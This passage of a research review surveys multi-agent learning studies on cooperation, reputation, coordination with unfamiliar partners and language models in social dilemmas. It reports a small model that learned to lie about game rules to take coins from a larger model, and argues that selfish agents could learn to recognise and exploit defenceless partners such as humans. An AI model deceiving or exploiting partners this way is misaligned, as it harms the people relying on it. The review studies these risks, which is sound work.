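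What agents learn depends a lot on how reputations are assigned. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 500 simple learners that played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Each agent saw its own reputation and its partner's. After each round, a central rule labelled the agents good or bad. The table shows the label each action earned under four of the rules tested.

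| Rule | Defecting on a bad partner | Defecting on a good partner | Cooperating with a bad partner | Cooperating with a good partner | What the population learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperation |
| Image Scoring | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | Defection |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good | Defection |

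Both successful rules let an agent refuse to cooperate with a cheat without damaging its own reputation. Under the other two, an agent that refuses gets the same label as the cheat. Agents that cooperated only with good partners competed with constant defectors for a while, and once there were enough of these cooperators, the whole population quickly switched to cooperating. The switch took fewer of them under Stern Judging than under Simple Standing.

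Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, describe a less successful 2021 study in which reputation did not produce cooperation from scratch unless its researchers added fixed cooperative agents or an extra reward. In preliminary results from a doctoral project, Chiva Gil found that the details of the learning algorithm matter a great deal.

Lin and colleagues studied a single selfish learner that joins a population with established rules. The learner has trouble connecting its actions to their results, because each act changes what one agent reports, which changes how others behave later. Standard algorithms learned to do the same thing in every situation. Lin and colleagues' agent builds models of the others from their public behaviour and uses them to trace the effect of each act. It reached 99% of the reward available under full cooperation. It also learned what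 to report about others, choosing both its reports and its actions to increase its own reward.

Chiva Gil writes that these agents cooperate because "their reputation becomes a valuable asset". But unlike direct retaliation, reputation can protect someone who has no power to hit back, as long as others are watching and would mind. Humans who had lost most of their leverage over AI systems might be safe if those systems judged one another by how they treated people. But their rule for judging would have to count humans as good. Under Stern Judging, an agent that helps someone with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation too, so a population that had labelled humans bad would punish any AI that was kind to them.

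### An agent that cooperates until provoked

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, combine reciprocity with something closer to a social preference. Their agent sees only its own rewards. It learns a Q-value for each combination of moves, and a model that predicts how its partner will respond to each of its own moves. It then swaps the roles, using its own Q-values to estimate how good the situation would be if it were the partner:

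cooperative value = own value + α × value in the partner's place

Here α sets how much weight the agent gives the partner's reward. Like Mohamed and colleagues' agents, this agent judges others by its own experience. It also learns a second policy with the plus sign changed to a minus, which makes it try to lower the partner's reward.

The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how much worse its partner's moves have been for it than a cooperative partner's would have been. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the second policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and goes back to cooperating.

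The switch was essential. Without it, a permanently cooperative agent earned 0.7 points against a selfish learner's 3.7 in a prisoner's dilemma that gave each player 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, or 4 to a defector and 0 to the cooperator it exploited. With α at 1, the formula predicts this, since cooperating with a defector is worth 0 + 4 = 4 to the agent and defecting is worth only 1 + 1 = 2. With the switch, the two players together earned 5.99 points out of a possible 6, compared with 2 when two selfish learners played each other. The selfish learner had learned to cooperate because defecting no longer earned it more points.

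Punishment was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup. A selfish learner and a permanently cooperative partner together earned 18 points, a selfish learner and a switching partner earned 16, and two selfish learners earned 14. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The switching agents attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 11,000 when cooperative agents played each other. Their second policy is close to what Macé and colleagues call spite, since the agent gains whenever its partner loses, and only the timer limits it.

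This agent should be the safest in this section for a partner that cooperates and can't retaliate. With α at 1, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3 = 6 to it and exploiting one is worth 4 + 0 = 4, so it should cooperate even without the threat of retaliation, though Morri and colleagues don't report a test of this. But the running total measures only what the agent loses, so the agent punishes a partner that stops helping because it is broken or exhausted just as it punishes one that cheats.

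### When only one side can apply pressure

People have good reasons to want agents that behave this way. An assistant that bargains for its owner will meet some strangers who try to cheat it, and an agent that always cooperated would earn about as little as Morri and colleagues' did. When two agents that can't be exploited meet, both owners can do well.

The mechanisms work because each agent can make the other worse off, and that balance may not hold between people and advanced AI. In Weis and colleagues' second step, the frozen agent watched how the other side behaved and chose the best available response, as a sensible person would in a negotiation. The newly trained agent used this to extract an unfair share. Both sides cooperated only in the third step, when each could extort the other. A person dealing with a far more capable system would be in the frozen agent's position, and would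 still see a partner that cooperated much of the time.

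## Does learned cooperation survive a change of partners?

Most of the agents in the last section were paired with the kinds of partners they had trained with. An AI that people use will encounter unfamiliar partners, many of them human, so researchers have also tested agents with partners they had not trained with. Many agents that cooperated almost perfectly in training did badly in these tests, even when both partners had exactly the same goal.

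### Two equally good conventions

Suppose two agents walk towards each other in a narrow corridor. Each gets 1 point if they pass and nothing if they collide. They pass if both keep left or both keep right. A population that trains together will settle on left or right by chance early in training, and its members will then always score 1 with each other.

Suppose an agent from that population is paired with one from a population that trained separately. If each population was equally likely to settle on left or right, half of these pairs share a convention and score 1, and the other half collide and score 0, so the average score with strangers is 0.5. Each convention works within its own population, so the training scores would not reveal the problem. Machine learning researchers call it overfitting when a learner relies on something that holds only in its training examples, which here are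 its training partners.

Ordinary self-play, in which agents train with copies of themselves, can lead them away from strategies that would work well with strangers. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two strangers each pull one of ten unlabelled levers and score only if they choose the same one. Matching on any of nine levers earns 1 point, and matching on the tenth earns 0.9. Agents trained by self-play learn to pull one of the nine and score 1 with their copies, but separately trained agents match only about one time in nine, so they average 0.11. They could score 0.9 by both pulling the tenth lever, which is the only one strangers can pick out from the rules alone. Self-play never settles on that lever because it always earns less in training. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses games with a similar structure,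 two equally good conventions and a safe fallback, to study how language models deal with unfamiliar partners.

### Secret codes in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, makes arbitrary conventions useless during training. Each agent still plays with a copy of itself, but in every game the program shuffles the interchangeable parts separately for each player. The lever that one agent sees as the third might be the seventh for its partner. If both agents pull the lever they see as the third, they fail to match eight times in nine. They always match if they both pull the 0.9 lever, which isn't shuffled with the others because its reward is different.

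Other-Play was tested on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players try to build five coloured stacks in order, for at most 25 points. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints about colour or rank. Good teams therefore develop codes that use hints to tell a partner what to do as well as what it holds. Swapping the colours doesn't change the game, so Other-Play shuffles them.

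The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design or random starting point. The last column below gives the cross-play score, which is the average score when an agent plays with others trained separately by the same method.

| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
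| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and practice at predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods look equally good if judged only by the first column of scores. In one mismatched pair of self-play agents, one agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but the other took it to mean "play your second card".

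Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with the researchers' best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives, which ends the game early, in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The sample is small, and the researchers call the results preliminary. The same self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with separately trained agents of exactly the same design, so its scores with those agents poorly predicted its scores with people.

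Other-Play requires the designers to know a game's symmetries, meaning which of its parts are interchangeable. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding a game's symmetries is computationally hard. They instead trained a series of agents, each learning to play well with the one before it. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but Cui and colleagues trained all the agents at the same time and got competitive results with unfamiliar partners, including a program that imitates human players. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) keeps Other-Play but has a program learn the symmetries.

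### Cooking with people

Programs trained by self-play have beaten the best humans at chess and Go without playing against humans in training. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for why this success doesn't carry over to cooperation. In a contest, an opponent's mistakes can only help an agent that prepared for a perfect opponent. In the paper's example, the agent chooses the move that guarantees 3 points and gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. When the two share a score, the agent chooses the move that leads to 8 points if its partner plays perfectly, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

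They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, and both get 20 points. Some agents trained by self-play, and others trained as part of a population that repeatedly replaced its worst members with altered copies of its best. A third group trained with a network that copied human moves. The researchers built this network from half of the roughly 16 games they recorded between people in each kitchen.

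Sixty people then played in five kitchens, with each person paired with only one kind of agent. Agents trained with the imitation human did better than the other two kinds in three kitchens and about as well as the better of those two in the remaining kitchens. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, where the partner was a second imitation human built from the other half of the recordings. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people work out how a rigid partner behaves and adjust to it. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents expected everyone to walk round in one direction, and often kept bumping into people until the people gave way. A team can therefore score well because the human did all the adapting.

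Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, asked whether varied artificial partners could replace the recordings. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that each could settle on its own conventions. They saved each agent three times: before it had learned anything, when it reached half its final score, and at the end.
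2. They froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent to do well with all of them. The partners couldn't adapt to the new agent, so it had to adapt to them.

Training with unskilled partners helped a great deal. With an imitation human, the new agent's team delivered an average of 10.6 dishes a game, but only 4.7 when training left out the two earlier, less skilled versions of each partner. With a partner that moved at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Adding training partners with different network designs didn't help further.

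Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with several kinds of agent. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more dishes than teams with any other kind, including agents trained with an imitation human, and people preferred it as a partner. The imitation human was built from only five recorded human games per kitchen, and the researchers kept half of that data for testing. One participant said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me". The Fictitious Co-Play agent also used both cooking pots about equally, as people do, while the others strongly favoured one.

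Moving around someone who is in the way looks considerate, but in this game it also earns points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a case in which an agent failed to accommodate its partner. In a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, a human was making tomato soup, but the Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored this and added onions, which made the soup worthless. All its training partners had learned, or were learning, to score points, so it had never needed to adapt to a partner who might simply dislike onions. Strouse and colleagues say their method does not guarantee that the agent's behaviour fits its partners' preferences or welfare.

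Training that covers more human habits can still help. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen scored higher with an agent trained on several distinct conventions than with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

### Alliances in Diplomacy

In Overcooked the partners share a score. Diplomacy is closer to ordinary life because its players have separate interests but need allies. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player needs 18 to win. In a draw, each player's share is the square of its centre count divided by the sum of everyone's squares. An army often needs another player's support to advance, and the supporting order must match the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so they can signal only through their moves.

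In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a purely competitive two-player version of Diplomacy, it beat leading human players with an average score of 78%. The researchers then put single agents into seven-player games with six copies of another agent. An agent as good as its opponents would average one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot is a strong earlier program that learned from human games. The "human-started" agent began with networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play.

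| Single player | Six other players | Single player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA evidently played very well among its own copies, since outsiders scored almost nothing against them. It was slightly below average among programs that had learned from human games, but the table doesn't show how it would do among people. Even a second DORA, trained by the same method from a different random start, did badly among copies of the first. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the game has several stable but incompatible ways of playing.

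A later agent did play with people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained it to maximise

expected reward − λ × (distance from human play)

The distance measures how far the agent's choice of moves departs from that of a network trained to imitate people. The larger λ is, the more closely the agent copies people instead of pursuing reward. In training, the agent used a low λ itself and modeled the other players as having a range of values. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had six humans and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. Two versions of the agent got higher average scores than anyone else who played more than two games.

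This is some evidence that human data already supplies part of an upbringing, since the agent learned from it the habits that let it form alliances with people. But the agent used those habits to win, and a player that understands what its allies expect can also judge when to betray them.

### The Melting Pot tests

Each of these experiments used one game. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a general test of how agents behave with strangers. The test has 21 games, called substrates, for two to sixteen players, including contests, games with fully shared interests, and social dilemmas such as Clean Up, its version of Cleanup. Developers may train their agents in these games for as long as they like. The agents are then tested in about 85 scenarios, each of which combines a game with a background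 population of players they have never met. No agent learns during the scenarios.

Designers can make a background population fairly easily by rewarding its members for specific events in the game, or by chaining several learned behaviours together with simple rules. In Clean Up, for example, one kind of background player cleans the river only if others are cleaning.

The newcomers' share of the seats determines what a scenario tests:

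- As residents, the agents under test are in the majority, and the question is whether their way of cooperating holds up when a few strangers join.
- As visitors, they are in the minority and have to notice and fit in with the habits of others.
- In universalisation tests there are no strangers. The researchers pick one agent and put copies of it in every seat, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

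The last test identifies agents that depend on others to do a job they have never learned. In a game about running chemical reactions, one kind of agent did well with its training partners and in other scenarios, but badly when all the players were copies of it. It and its training partners had divided up the work, so a group of identical specialists couldn't do all of it.

Leibo and colleagues trained groups of agents with three learning algorithms, giving each agent a billion training steps. For every game that wasn't a pure contest, they also trained a prosocial version of each group, whose members shared their rewards. They scored each kind of agent by the average reward that the tested agents earned, scaled so that the worst performer in a scenario got 0 and the best got 1.

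Overall, the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones. One reason was the credit problem that comes with any team reward, which can produce lazy agents. Another was how they fared with unfamiliar partners. In the stag hunt and in a game based on two concertgoers who prefer different composers, prosocial agents trained with two of the algorithms did about as well in training as the selfish agents, but scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had met only cooperators and had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them, as Peysakhovich and Lerer had warned.

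In Clean Up the result was the opposite, and only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random play. Cleaning the river earns nothing for the agent that does it, and none of the selfish learners overcame this problem. Even agents trained directly on the test scenarios for their own reward did poorly. Leibo and colleagues conclude that a good agent would have to balance selfishness and prosociality according to circumstances.

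The main score is a strange measure of prosocial behaviour, though, because it counts only what the tested agents earn, so an agent that gave things up for the background players would lose points. Leibo and colleagues therefore also measured how the background players fared in scenarios where the tested agents weren't in the majority, leaving out pure contests. On average, the background players earned more when the tested agents were prosocial, except in the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents hadn't learned to do the work. In the game of Chicken, prosocial agents greatly raised the background players' earnings but made those earnings slightly less equal, probably because not every background player found a prosocial agent to exploit.

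So sharing rewards in training made agents better partners for strangers, though they did worse themselves. But they may have kept cooperating out of habit, like the agent that kept collecting useless keys. Their behaviour with defectors fits habit better than it fits care that includes any self-protection.

Agents can also score low for reasons unrelated to their partners. None of the agents learned to cook in the Melting Pot kitchens. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), an expanded version, explains that its tests left out the extra rewards that most earlier work on such kitchens gave agents for useful intermediate steps. Carroll and colleagues, for instance, rewarded putting an onion in a pot or picking up a dish at the right time, and phased these rewards out during training. Without these rewards, two agents exploring at random hardly ever deliver a soup together, so they have nothing to learn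 from.

Melting Pot later became the basis of a contest for agents from outside research groups. According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), a score above 1 meant that the agents earned more than the best of the standard agents in Melting Pot 2.0, and a score below 0 meant that they earned less than the worst. This scoring has the same weakness as the original measure, since an entry can gain points by exploiting background players as well as by cooperating with them. *Beyond the high score* therefore compares entries' results with the cooperative demands of each scenario to estimate the abilities behind each score. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the 2024 Concordia contest, which gave language models a similar kind of test.

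### Rules that help nobody

The visitor tests reward agents for fitting in, whatever the local habits are. In one Melting Pot game, players earn points when they meet someone who has chosen the same colour, whichever colour the population settles on. In another, berries grow faster if everyone plants the same colour, but players prefer to eat different colours. A shared convention helps the group in both games, even if the choice is arbitrary.

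Punishment can also sustain a rule that helps nobody. Suppose harmless blue berries in an orchard are worth 1 point each, but players impose a 5-point fine on anyone they see eating one. If the chance of being seen is above one in five, a selfish player does better to leave the berries alone. A player loses half a point by firing the beam that imposes the fine, but still has a reason to fire it if players also fine anyone who lets an offender go. If letting an offender go carries a one-in-five risk of a 5-point fine, the player loses 1 point on average by doing so, which is more than the half point lost by firing.

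Each player in this orchard obeys and enforces the rule out of self-interest, and they are all worse off because good fruit rots. A newcomer that learned by trial and error would pick up both habits. Someone who saw it pass by the berries and fine a thief might well think it had acquired a sense of right and wrong.

So the society in a simulated childhood can teach an agent to respect rules that aren't any good. Strouse and colleagues raise a related worry, that an agent adapting to a single partner might adapt to one who wants to harm somebody else.

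### What varied partners leave open

Training with many kinds of partner clearly reduces overfitting. It teaches agents not to rely on private codes, to work with people who are slow or unskilled, and to follow as well as lead. An AI without these abilities would be of little use, however much it cared. But in Hanabi and Overcooked all the players share one score, so an agent gives nothing up by adapting to its partner.

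When interests conflict, an agent can cooperate with every stranger it meets for strategic reasons. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from earlier sections, with a weight of 0.9 on the next round, suppose some strangers play grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, and the rest always cooperate. A selfish agent can't tell the two kinds apart without defecting, because both cooperate as long as it does.

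| | Against grim trigger | Against a constant cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 30 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 50 |

If f is the share of strangers who play grim trigger, defecting earns 14f + 50(1 − f) on average and cooperating earns 30. Cooperating is therefore better if f is above five ninths, or about 56%. A selfish agent in such a population will treat everybody well, including those who could never have retaliated. Testing it with new strangers from the same mixture would not distinguish it from an agent that cares about them, no matter how many tests were run.

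The agent cooperates with strangers who can't retaliate because they look like the others. If it can recognise them, it earns 50 points from each by defecting and loses nothing elsewhere. Training with varied co-players encourages agents to learn to tell partners apart, as Weis and colleagues' agents did. Humans would be easy for an AI to recognise. If each agent still kept its own points, adding partners as slow and defenceless as humans to the training population would therefore not protect people, because it would give the agents practice in picking out such partners.

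## Do language models gain anything from multi-agent training?

Most of the agents in the last few sections were small networks trained from scratch. A language model starts with habits learned from human writing, and training it among other agents might teach it to resist exploitation. The training might also keep the model's good habits from fading, make them fade faster, or give it a new concern for others. To tell which of these has happened, researchers need to know how models behave without the training.

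### How cooperative models already are

Some widely used models have been very generous in single-round games. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested four models that answer directly and four related versions that reason step by step first. In their public goods game, four players each choose whether to put their points into a common pot, which is doubled and shared equally. Each point a player contributes therefore returns half a point to that player and gives half a point to each of the others. Everyone does well if all contribute, but each player earns more by keeping its own points. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials.

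| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 96 | 93 |

The OpenAI and Google models that reason cooperated far less than those that don't. Reasoning hardly affected Claude, and DeepSeek's model seldom cooperated even without it. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o split the public goods decision into smaller steps before answering. Its cooperation rate fell by about 60% with five or six steps, and was 33% with fifteen. In one trial, the last step the model listed was ensuring self-interest, so some of the extra reasoning was about how to be selfish.

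Another of their games, the dictator game, tests care more directly. One player decides how to split some money, and the other can't respond. A selfish player would keep everything, but GPT-4o gave away 50% on average, o1 gave 42%, and even the least generous model, DeepSeek-R1, gave 28%. The game ends there, so strategy can't explain these gifts. However, a model that has never been rewarded for its winnings has no use for them, so it gives up nothing by sharing. It may just be imitating how decent people behave in the text it was trained on.

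This kind of generosity can decline when a model has selfish partners. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o alone earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 alone earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding. GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, and in groups with two of each, cooperation ended below 50%.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar gap in a longer public goods game, in which seven agents running on the same model could also pay to reward or punish one another. Each could contribute up to 20 tokens a round. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 on average, about as much as people did in the experiment the game came from (18.3), while o1-mini contributed 5.4. But the average contribution of another reasoning model, o3-mini, rose with its reasoning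 effort setting, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high.

The o3-mini groups gained nothing from the extra contributions. At high effort they earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned by contributing nothing and punishing nobody. Punishing takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target, which probably explains much of the loss.

### When the instructions are selfish

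Newer models defect in single-round games whether they reason or not. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on four social dilemmas. The average score was 0.07, where 0 means everybody defected and 1 means everybody cooperated. Only the oldest model, GPT-4o, cooperated often, about half the time in most of the games.

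But the researchers told every model to maximise its own points, which in a single round means defecting. The result shows that newer models carry out a selfish instruction competently, not what they would do without one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left goals out of their prompts, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games in ways that make cooperation more rewarding. In some versions, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. In others, players met new partners and could see those partners' records. Players could also hand their decision to a mediator, a program that plays for everyone who uses it and follows a strategy announced in advance. Or they could sign contracts to pay each other for particular moves. Finally, the researchers simulated a population in which the better-scoring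 models gradually replaced the others.

| Change to the game | Average score | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their own records visible | 0.32 | not tested |
| New partners, with their past partners' records also visible | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

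The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own points and which strategies were stable, so capable models can already work out when cooperation serves them. Like reward in training, selection then favoured cooperation where it was advantageous and removed what little there was where it wasn't. The models were worst at using reputations. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record, which makes no strategic sense.

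### What happens between pretraining and release

The usual training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may also make it less cooperative, even though the training involves no games. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open models at three stages: after pretraining, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. At each stage, copies of the same model played one another for 200 rounds and saw either the last two rounds or the last forty.

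When the models could see forty past rounds instead of two, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points in the models after the first stage of fine-tuning, and 11 points after the second. With forty rounds visible, the models from both fine-tuning stages also cooperated less than the base models in all six two-action games. In one of these games, each of three players could give up some points so that the other two gained. The base models gave up points in about 54% of decisions, compared with 13% to 16% after the first stage and 9% to 12% after the second.

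Some of the base models' apparent tendency to cooperate may be a failure to understand the game, so later training may not simply have made a kind model less kind. In the giving game, their rate of giving was near one half and hardly moved when Liu and colleagues cut the total benefit of a gift from 2.4 times its cost to 1.1 times. That looks more like guessing than generosity. But guessing can't be the whole explanation, because the base models cooperated about 87% of the time in a game about joining a shared project.

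Models also struggle with partners they don't know. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports the results of the 2024 Concordia contest, in which 25 teams wrote programs to steer the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, through text-based situations such as workers deciding whether to strike, merchants haggling over fruit, and two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders. In situations the teams hadn't seen, the entries averaged 0.43, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. Only five did clearly better than a baseline agent designed to act rationally. The entries fell furthest short when they had to persuade others, negotiate or discourage antisocial behaviour.

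Several teams said their agents had done much better in the practice situations, so some had probably overfitted to them, as Hanabi players overfit to their partners. Gemma 2 9B is also far weaker than today's leading models, so the score is weak evidence about how those would do. The teams also didn't retrain the model, but only wrote code around it.

### What individual rewards do to a language model

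Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, did retrain models, in three two-player games of ten rounds each:

- **The prisoner's dilemma**, with the same payoffs as in the first section. The researchers called the moves A and B and never named the game, so that the models couldn't simply recall what they had read about it.
- **Split No-Comm**, in which the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to each player, and both can see all the values. Each player asks for some number of each item. If together they ask for more than there is, the game divides the items in proportion to the requests.
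- **Trust-and-Split**, in which the players divide ten coins after each has sent one message. Each gets a secret hand from rock-paper-scissors. The player with the winning hand values a coin at 10 points and the other values it at 1, so they have to tell each other what they hold to find out who should get the coins.

If both players in Trust-and-Split ask for all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other. Each averages 27.5 points a round if they take turns having the winning hand. If instead they are honest and the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other gets 100 points, and each averages 50 over time. A player with the losing hand can always gain 5 points by asking for everything, but this takes 50 from its partner.

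The researchers first used naive multi-agent training, in which each model plays copies of itself. Small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model at first earned more than constant defectors would, then gradually fell to their level. In the other two games, the Qwen models did better than greedy players for a while before becoming greedy too, and the others became greedy right away. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

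This result fits one of the three predictions about multi-agent training, that it does damage. Pope's formula for reward training also predicts it, because asking for everything scored better each time. So, at least in small models, pretraining on human writing did not protect against a reward that favoured greed.

Piche and colleagues also trained a greedy agent to beat a stronger model. They froze GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at its low reasoning setting and trained a much smaller Qwen model against it in Trust-and-Split. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to beat the large one, and its lead kept growing. One of its tricks was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B would accept this. The large model's reasoning dealt with arithmetic, not with whether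 its partner might be lying. A single run against GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, had the same result.

GPT-OSS-120B cooperates too readily to protect its own interests, so a model like it would need some training against cheats before bargaining on anyone's behalf. The small model's behaviour is more worrying. It learned to lie because lying brought in coins, although nobody rewarded the lying itself. Ngo feared that competition among agents would teach deception in this way.

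### Sharing the reward

A team reward removed the greedy behavior. When each agent learned from the sum of both players' points, pairs in Trust-and-Split averaged 49.9 points each, almost the maximum. These agents scored much lower with strangers. The table shows the average points per round for each kind of pairing. "Greedy" agents learned from their own points, "summed" agents learned from the total, and Advantage Alignment is the researchers' own method.

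| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed | Summed | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The summed agents did worse against greedy agents than simple generosity would explain. An agent that asked for all the coins when it had the winning hand, and none when it didn't, would average 25 points against a partner that always asked for everything. The summed agents got 17.5, so they must sometimes have given up coins that were worth more to them than to their partner, which lowered the total they had been trained to raise. If they had learned to care about the total, or about their partner, they didn't act on that well with unfamiliar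 partners. They had probably learned to trust whatever their partner told them, which had always worked in training.

### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate with each other and can't be exploited. LOLA, the opponent-shaping method from an earlier section, has a similar goal, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Advantage Alignment, which some of the same researchers had first developed for small networks, gets a similar effect by changing how much credit each move receives.

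The credit depends on the advantage of a move, which is how much better a player's score from that point on turned out than in comparison games that began the same way. In ordinary training, a move with a positive advantage for the agent becomes more likely. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

credit = A₁(now) + β × γ × A₂(now) × [γ × A₁(one round ago) + γ² × A₁(two rounds ago) + …]

A₁ is the agent's own advantage and A₂ is its partner's. The discount γ makes older rounds count for less, and β sets how strong the extra term is. The part in square brackets is positive if the agent has been doing well lately and negative if it has been doing badly.

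Suppose that β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values the researchers used for the prisoner's dilemma, and that cooperating now has an advantage of −2 for the agent and 3 for its partner. Ordinary training would discourage cooperation. If there was only one previous round, and the agent's advantage in it was 2, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 2.43. The credit is then −2 + 2.43 = 0.43, so training encourages cooperation. If the previous round's advantage was −2, the credit is −2 − 2.43 = −4.43, and training discourages cooperation more strongly than ordinary training would.

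Over many games, the agent learns to help a partner when things have gone well and to hurt it when they haven't. Cooperating then becomes the partner's best choice too. The method requires access to both players' rewards during training, but not afterwards. In half of the games, the agent played an older version of itself so that it wouldn't get used to a single partner.

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B this way eight times in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with themselves and with constant cooperators, and lost only the first round to constant defectors. In Split No-Comm, pairs averaged 109.8 points each, about 86% of the maximum, while greedy pairs got 82.5. The researchers then froze these agents and trained new greedy learners against them, as they had with GPT-OSS-120B. This time the learners couldn't gain an advantage and ended up cooperating.

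Simple instructions were much less effective. An untrained model prompted to copy its partner's last move did so in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't cooperate robustly in the other two games.

Training with other agents was not enough on its own. When the researchers set β to 0 but kept the older versions as partners, every run still produced greedy agents. The untrained model didn't cooperate well either. In a version of the experiment where learning stalled and the agents stayed close to their starting behaviour, they earned about 27 points in Trust-and-Split, no more than greedy agents. So the successful agents had learned during training to use their messages to send the coins where they were worth most. This supports Shear's view that models need practice with others to acquire some social skills, though the practice helped only with the right reward.

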